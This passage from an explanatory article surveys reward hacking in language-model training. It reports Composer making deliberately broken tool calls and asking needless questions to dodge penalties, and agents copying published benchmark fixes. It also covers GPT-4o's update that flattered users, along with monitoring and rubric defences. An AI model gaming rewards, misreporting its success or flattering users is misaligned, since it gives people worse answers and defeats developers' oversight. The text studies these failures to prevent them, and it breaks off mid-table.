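Judges can also favour features unrelated to the rubric, such as self-praise. These preferences are hard to study because a real judge has many of them at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) introduced one known preference at a time. One judge scored answers normally, while another added a bonus of 0.5 if a particular feature was present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the total and could track the normal score separately.

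They tried four features (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format) on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the format in the health tasks, perhaps because the model produced these features so rarely that training had few chances to reward them.

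The researchers expected the model to discover a bonus sooner if successful answers already tended to have the feature it rewards. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means successful answers have the feature more often.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
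|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. If an airline agent's good replies often contain an apology, training will at first make apologies more common because they accompany good replies, and the agent will soon receive any extra score the judge gives for apologising.

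Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted preference and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A short training run might therefore end before the worst problem appears.

### Signs that training should stop

A developer could look for reward hacking by having a strong panel mark answers throughout training, but this is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. The model first writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt. The software then calculates how probable the same model finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

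gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A gap of −0.4 means each token (a word or part of a word) is typically about two-thirds as likely without the rubric, since e^(−0.4) is 0.67. As training teaches the model to answer as if it had seen the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria, even if the judge's reward is still rising.

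In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it didn't show when to stop. In the medical runs with that judge, choosing the stopping point by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing it by the training reward. The gap works as a stopping signal, but stopping at the right time made only a modest difference in these runs.

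The gap also can't reveal flaws in the rubric itself, because it measures only whether the model has absorbed the rubric. If the rubric encourages long answers and doesn't address padding, a model that learns to pad its answers will appear to keep improving.

Wang and colleagues tested another approach, in which an AI agent reads the training logs. The agent saw the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted preference or the separate scores. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what trick the model might have learned, measured how common the trick was, and searched for the step where it started to become much more common. The best version detected all six cases of hacking, and its estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each missed three cases, since a cheerful or oddly formatted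 answer doesn't look suspicious on its own. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a strong judge is enough to prevent reward hacking by comparing answers to 500 medical questions from the original model and the model trained using the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without them.

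In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

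Only completeness improved. The same pattern appeared in the other three runs, and the overall decline was more than twice as large with the weak judge as with the strong one. The decline was smallest in science with the strong judge, where the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

The panel had its own criteria, however. It had to score conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall score, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The result therefore depends partly on criteria that penalise the habits the training rubric encouraged. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying, because few people would want a medical answer with more mistakes, whatever length they prefer.

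Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics ask for. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something. Nearly half was for specific statements, and the rest was for lists of items, mentions of a topic, disclaimers, and style. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead someone.

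During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not correlate with the number of criteria met. The trained model apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false. The extra mistakes could still harm a patient who acts on them.

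The quality of the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions declined less, by 0.24 points overall. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on things an answer should avoid, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this better balance explains the smaller effects. But it can't explain the smaller decline in quality, because the model was trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases. A more likely reason is that these answers lengthened less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

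The study has three main limitations. The final reference is a set of language models, which may share blind spots with the training judges. The researchers did only one training run in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The evidence about the cause is correlational, since they never trained a model on more balanced rubrics.

### Testing the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) fills some of these gaps by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, three times each, on medical rubrics from the same collection. The 4B model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the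 physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important decision by adding easy items. Before any training, they tested this by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

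They then kept the wording of every criterion but put related criteria into groups, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the headache example, suppose one group contains naming the cause and making no false claim, with a combined weight of 7, and another contains the other two criteria, with a combined weight of 5. The short answer still earns 7/12, or 0.58. The long answer loses credit for the first group because of its false claim and earns 5/12, or 0.42, so the short answer now scores higher. This method is milder than the multiplication Cao and colleagues used, because a failure cancels the credit for one group instead of the whole score.

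Grouping recovered about a third of the points lost on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% recovered almost none of them, so length alone did not explain the loss. The full method, ProRubric, also adds a sentence to each group describing a failure that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, 10.8 points higher than the ordinary sum, and its score on the detailed criteria also rose slightly.

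This is good evidence that the way of combining criteria matters, because the criteria stayed the same. But 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. A model trained to imitate the example answers that came with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, scored higher than the untrained model on the same measure. A developer who has good example answers should probably try imitation training first.

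The results also vary by subject. When two judges from different companies compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Without a rubric, the result can therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of judge, which is a reason to use more than one.

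### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout adds little overhead to training. At each step, it leaves out a new random 30–50% of a question's criteria when it calculates the reward. It scores all 16 answers to the question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hoped that this would make tricks less reliable. For example, a model that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" on every question, but with dropout this earns reward only part of the time.

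On average, leaving out criteria changes only the size of an answer's lead over the other answers, and the training algorithm rescales that anyway. What it adds is noise. If each criterion has probability f of being absent, the variance of an answer's lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the answer's result on it differs from the average. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 4 points spread over four criteria with a weight of 1. With f = 0.5, the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer's lead and 1 for the second's. The algorithm receives a steadier signal from the answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation.

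The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from other datasets. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B.

| | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
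| Medicine, about half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the highest score, but it slowed the decline that followed. On the science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Using all the criteria but stopping training at the peak would have given a score of 67.5, much better than the 57.4 that dropout averaged later on. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

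Nearly all the settings had a single training run. The exception was the 4B model in medicine, trained with half the criteria left out (dropout). The reported run scored 26.2, compared with 23.2 without dropout, but a second dropout run scored only 23.1. Most of the other gains in medicine are smaller than the difference between these two runs with the same setup, and could be due to chance. The gains in science are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

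Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all ask for a step-by-step solution and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups, so all three disappear 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the same medical setting with two runs of each method. Comparing the earlier run of each would have put Block Dropout 1.1 points behind.

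Dropout can't add anything the rubric lacks. The stronger judge in these tests also used rubrics to grade answers, so the results don't show whether people would find the answers better overall.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a loop that looks for missing criteria before training begins. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A judge confirms that the answer passes, and another model confirms that it has a serious fault. A repair model then revises the rubric so that the answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

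In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker writes that the capital is Paris, which is in Asia, and gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. For an airline, the attacker might write a polite conversation that follows every listed step but ends by promising a forbidden refund.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question scored the better answer higher in 70.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When a model listed possible weaknesses without writing a bad answer, the figure was only 71.7%. A concrete bad answer seems to help because another model can check whether the fault is real. The average number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark),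 so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

They also used these rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure, though mostly by small margins over the next-best method. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method.

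This is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. The models did well on measures that adjust for length and formatting, which suggests that they weren't just padding their answers. But the researchers didn't track an exploitation rate or compare the training reward with a stronger judge's scores over time. Because the attacker is a language model, it will find only faults that it can think of and that another model recognises. An airline could add to the attacker's attempts by asking experienced supervisors how they would write a terrible reply that passes every check.

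### Adding criteria during training

Some faults appear only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch them. At each training step, another language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into new criteria with their own weights. This adds about eight criteria per question after duplicates are removed.

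One of the original rubrics, for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids scores the same as one that adds something useful. Comparing the two answers can reveal the difference in quality. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence and practicality, and some directly targeted gaming, such as one against listing too many things.

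Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday requests. The table shows how often a judge on AlpacaEval preferred its answers to the reference model's, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
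| The same, plus new criteria during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on human-written rubrics seems to have greatly improved the model, but the improvement disappears after adjusting for answer length. This fits the later finding that rubrics encourage long answers, and shows that human-written rubrics do too. Adding criteria during training raised the length-adjusted rate by 2.4 points, or by 3.5 points in another version that compared the model with the original model.

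On separate questions with fixed, human-written rubrics, the average score rose from 61.0 with the original criteria to 63.2 with the added ones. The method depends on the comparing model's judgment. If an airline's agent started ending every conversation with a generous promise, the comparing model might treat this as an improvement and write a criterion that rewards it. Giving that model the airline's policy would make this less likely. The fixed list of general requirements did almost as well on the adjusted measure and needs no extra comparisons during training, so it is sensible to try it first.

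## How Cursor's coding agent gamed its users' feedback

A company with many users can score an agent by how those users react, without writing a rubric. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its own coding model, Composer, partly in this way. When a programmer asks for a change, Composer reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. The programmer may then keep the edits, delete them or complain, and Cursor turns these reactions into rewards. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*), and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

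### A new version every five hours

Companies usually train coding agents on simulated tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* why Cursor also trains on live use. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer closely, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer. Each cycle of live training has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version of Composer.
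2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version to make sure it isn't significantly worse. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn mostly from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the algorithm works best when the model it updates is the one that produced the scored attempts. Training on attempts from an older version is harder and more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

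Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These figures come without starting values or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 60% of edits persisted before, 61.4% would persist afterwards.

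Persistence shows whether people kept the agent's work. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a similar measure, the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes still present after fixed periods. But people also keep bad code they haven't read and delete good code when their plans change.

Cursor measures dissatisfaction by having a language model read what the user writes after the agent responds. Heule and Katz treat a pasted error message as a reliable sign of failure and a move to the next feature as a strong sign of success. This method misses users who give up without complaining and users who move on because they haven't noticed a fault. Latency is easy to measure exactly, but a faster answer can be worse.

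### Breaking tool calls to avoid a penalty

Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as one in the wrong format. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

A simplified model shows why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for a real attempt is

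p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is below zero whenever p is less than one half, so on those tasks a broken call does better than an honest attempt.

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the model, a broken call then scores −1, so an attempt has a higher expected reward whenever its chance of success, p, is above zero. With a 1% chance of success, for example, the expected reward is −0.98.

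The broken calls could arise without a plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely. Broken calls are discarded, so they never become less likely in this way, and on hard tasks they gradually replace real attempts.

The exploit also makes training look more successful than it is. Suppose Composer earns a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If it succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100, its average reward is 0.2. If it makes broken tool calls on 20 of the 40 tasks it would have failed, those tasks are discarded and the average over the remaining 80 rises to 0.5, although it solves no more tasks. The revised τ-bench has a similar weakness, since it excludes runs in which the agent keeps returning malformed replies. An airline that left transferred customer calls out of its agent's training data would also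 encourage the agent to transfer difficult customers.

A reward of zero for doing nothing can also be useful. Cursor had earlier used one to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users lost mainly suggestions they didn't want. Showing nothing does a Tab user no harm, but a Composer user who has asked for a change still needs it after a broken call.

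Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method than counting the whole trajectory as a failure, because it corrects only the step that went wrong. This matters when an agent makes hundreds of calls, recovers from one bad one and finishes the task. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a hint there that lists the available tools. It then measures how the hint changes the model's choices at that step, and trains the model to make those choices without the hint.

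### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

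The incentive resembles the one for broken calls, except that a question is sometimes the best response. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, and a question earns 0. One request is ambiguous, so an immediate edit has a 50% chance of success, but asking first would raise this to 90%. Another request is clear but difficult, and an edit has a 30% chance of success whether or not the agent asks. The expected reward for that edit is −0.4, so the agent earns more by asking, even though the answer won't help.

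One possible solution is to give each question the reward of the edit that follows, minus a small penalty for taking the user's time, and to count a conversation as a failure if it never reaches the requested edit. With a penalty of 0.1, asking about the ambiguous request earns 0.7 and editing at once earns 0. For the difficult request, asking earns −0.5 and editing earns −0.4. Asking then earns more than editing only when the answer is useful. Jackson and colleagues don't give Cursor's own formula.

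A program can detect every invalid tool call, but it can't detect whether a clarifying question was necessary. Asking more questions might even be an improvement. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that the agent Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. The edit rate can also fall for innocent reasons, such as users asking more often for help understanding existing code, which was the most common specific request in those sessions.

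The exploit could also improve all three measures in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose an agent makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep half. Overall, users keep 74% of the edits. If the agent stops making the risky ones, that figure rises to 90%, though users get less done. Questions may also be quicker to produce than edits and provoke fewer complaints. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain says the company looks for consistent movement across several measures and doesn't optimise just one. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't work when the same exploit improves every measure.

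Frequent updates can also hide a gradual change. If each version makes 1% fewer edits than the last, no single update looks alarming, but after 30 versions, or about six days, the agent makes 26% fewer edits. A developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as the previous one, using the same requests each time.

Some of those requests need to be clear and call for an edit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for ambiguous prompts and for questions that the agent should answer without editing the code. An agent that never edited anything would pass every test of the second kind.

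### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including any flaw in how Cursor collects and converts feedback. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users will notice if their work doesn't get done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but both exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users wanted working tool calls, and Cursor was discarding the evidence that they weren't getting them.

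The argument is stronger when the alternative is a simulation that contains the answer. Composer 2.5 trained on tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case, it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent can sometimes copy the published fix, which isn't possible with a user's new bug. Composer 2.5 solved 74.7% of the tasks normally, but 54.0% when it couldn't search the project's later history or most of the internet. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, but an audit of another model, Opus 4.8, found that it had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes.

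Users can penalise only the faults they notice, and Composer receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users will usually complain about a crash in that time, but a security flaw may stay hidden until somebody exploits it months later. Suppose users keep 80% of careful edits and 85% of quick ones that leave a security hole. If a kept edit scores +1 and a rejected one scores −1, the careful edits average 0.6 and the insecure ones 0.7, so training favours the insecure ones.

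Independent evidence shows that users can keep more of an agent's code even when it is less secure. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code with sessions in which people and the agent wrote it together. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in the first group and 55.9% in the second. An automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group, about three times the 0.15 in the second. Not all of the scanner's warnings are real dangers, and the two groups may have worked on different kinds of software. Even so, a metric based on how much code users keep would have ranked the group with more flagged vulnerabilities higher.

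*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), however, compared proposed code changes on GitHub and found no type of vulnerability significantly more common in agents' changes than in people's. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.5% of Cursor's changes and 2.2% of people's. So live training may not have made Composer's code less secure, but if it did, a rising persistence rate wouldn't show it.

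Maintenance problems also take time to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of both increases came from having more code, though complexity was still about 9% higher after accounting for size. The study can't show the effect of Composer's live training, because most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, before that training began. Still, its results show that an hour is too short to judge an agent's effect on a project.

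Waiting longer for feedback would catch more of these faults but would conflict with the five-hour cycle. In 30 days, Cursor could release 144 newer versions, so the feedback would be about a model it had already replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and are adapting the training to feedback that arrives every few hours or less often. That will help users judge finished work, but it won't reveal a flaw that stays hidden for months. A security scanner can check edits immediately, so Cursor could add one to the tests that each new version has to pass.

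### Asking support workers while they work

Airbnb, the accommodation company, gets feedback by asking for it directly. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which the "agent" is a human support worker. A language model retrieves documents and drafts two replies to a customer's message. The worker then makes four kinds of annotation:

- which draft is better, and by how much
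- whether they used a draft, and why
- whether the retrieved documents were relevant
- what information was missing.

A person and a language model check these annotations against the reply the worker sent. They flag, for example, cases where the worker preferred one draft but used the other. Airbnb then retrains the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. In the trial, 40 workers annotated more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, without falling behind colleagues who weren't annotating. Updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

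The table compares the original system with versions trained on annotations made separately from customer service ("offline") and during it ("live"). All the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
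| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Workers also adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions than before. Training on live annotations gave better results than training on offline ones on every measure, but the test cases came from the same live process, which probably favoured the model trained on live annotations. Models scored helpfulness, and they agreed with experts only about 80% of the time.

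An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows why it helps to record both what workers say and what they do. When they trained a model only on drafts that workers clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the documents the model cited and those a person would cite fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they used only preferred drafts that workers had also adopted, the overlap rose to 0.137, and helpfulness was 0.718.

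This feedback takes longer to give than Cursor's, with each of the four steps typically taking one to two minutes. Some of it can wait until the conversation is over. In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, delay made little difference to the first three kinds of annotation, but reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes on missing information when workers wrote them immediately and 63.9% when they wrote them later. The researchers warn that workers may tire of annotating, which their trial was too short to test.

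Support workers can't foresee every delayed harm, but they know the company's rules and read each draft before the customer does. At an airline, a worker could reject a draft that promised a refund the airline doesn't allow. The customer might be satisfied with the same draft until the money failed to arrive.

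## When user approval is the metric

An airline could also ask its customers to rate the agent with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are nearly free, and customers give their opinion directly, whereas Cursor has to infer it from behaviour. But when OpenAI added such ratings to ChatGPT's training in April 2025, it had to withdraw the new version within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,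 which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correct answer 0.1 higher than a flattering wrong one, while user ratings score it 0.2 lower. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the correct answer wins only when

0.1(1 − w) > 0.2w

which means w must be below one third. At a weight of 30%, training still favours the correct answer, and at 35% it favours flattery.

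OpenAI tested the update in three ways before releasing it. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

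For the third check, a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model, and some felt that something was slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

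OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in a post that the previous version was too sycophantic as well.

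OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when A/B results were good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less, and outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

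ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and much of the harm arose in personal conversations that an airline's agent would rarely have. An airline can also check replies against its policy and booking records, whereas no database shows whether a business idea is good. But the incentive to please people is the same. A customer who asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids will probably rate a promise to pay it higher than a refusal, and an A/B test that counts only ratings and return visits can't detect a fault that customers like.

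### Why more ratings don't correct a bias

Ratings can be wrong because of noise or bias. Random noise averages out over many ratings, but bias pushes them in the same direction, so collecting more only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Suppose a rater approves 80% of flattering wrong answers and 60% of blunt correct ones. A second, careless rater wants to approve only correct answers but presses the wrong button 40% of the time, and so approves 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table shows how likely each rater is to give the wrong answers a higher approval rate than the correct ones, counting a tie as half.

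| Ratings of each kind of answer | Careless rater | Rater who likes flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 99.9% |

With 100 ratings of each kind, the careless rater's results are almost certainly right and the other rater's are almost certainly wrong. This is also why the benefit of extra data in Gao and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to user ratings. In that experiment, a large reward model both made the choices and defined what counted as a good answer, so its choices couldn't be biased.

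Detecting bias in user ratings requires other information. An expert could check whether 200 rated answers are correct, then compare the approval rates of the correct and incorrect answers. If there were 100 of each, a gap of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 6, so the expert would almost certainly notice that something was wrong.

### Approval compared with benefit

People seem to prefer flattery to more useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right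 and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

The effect was similar across personalities and attitudes to AI, so it isn't limited to unusually vulnerable people. But this experiment measured participants' intentions rather than their actions, and some participants may have been in the right. The other experiment avoided the second problem by using written scenarios in which most human readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Its effects were larger, but participants were only imagining themselves in the conflict.

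Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by agreeing that strangers were persecuting the user. Users gave conversations with such replies a thumbs up more often than average.

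Ratings were well below average when users had already acted on what the chatbot said, often with regret. But they were above average when users had adopted a false belief, perhaps because a convincing falsehood can seem helpful. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply, and the most serious cases of each type of distortion occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

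Meta has trained a chatbot on such reactions and tested it on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, which users attach to about 0.1% of replies. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained a Llama model on a mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The table compares models trained with two different weights on predicted hearts with one trained without them.

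| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
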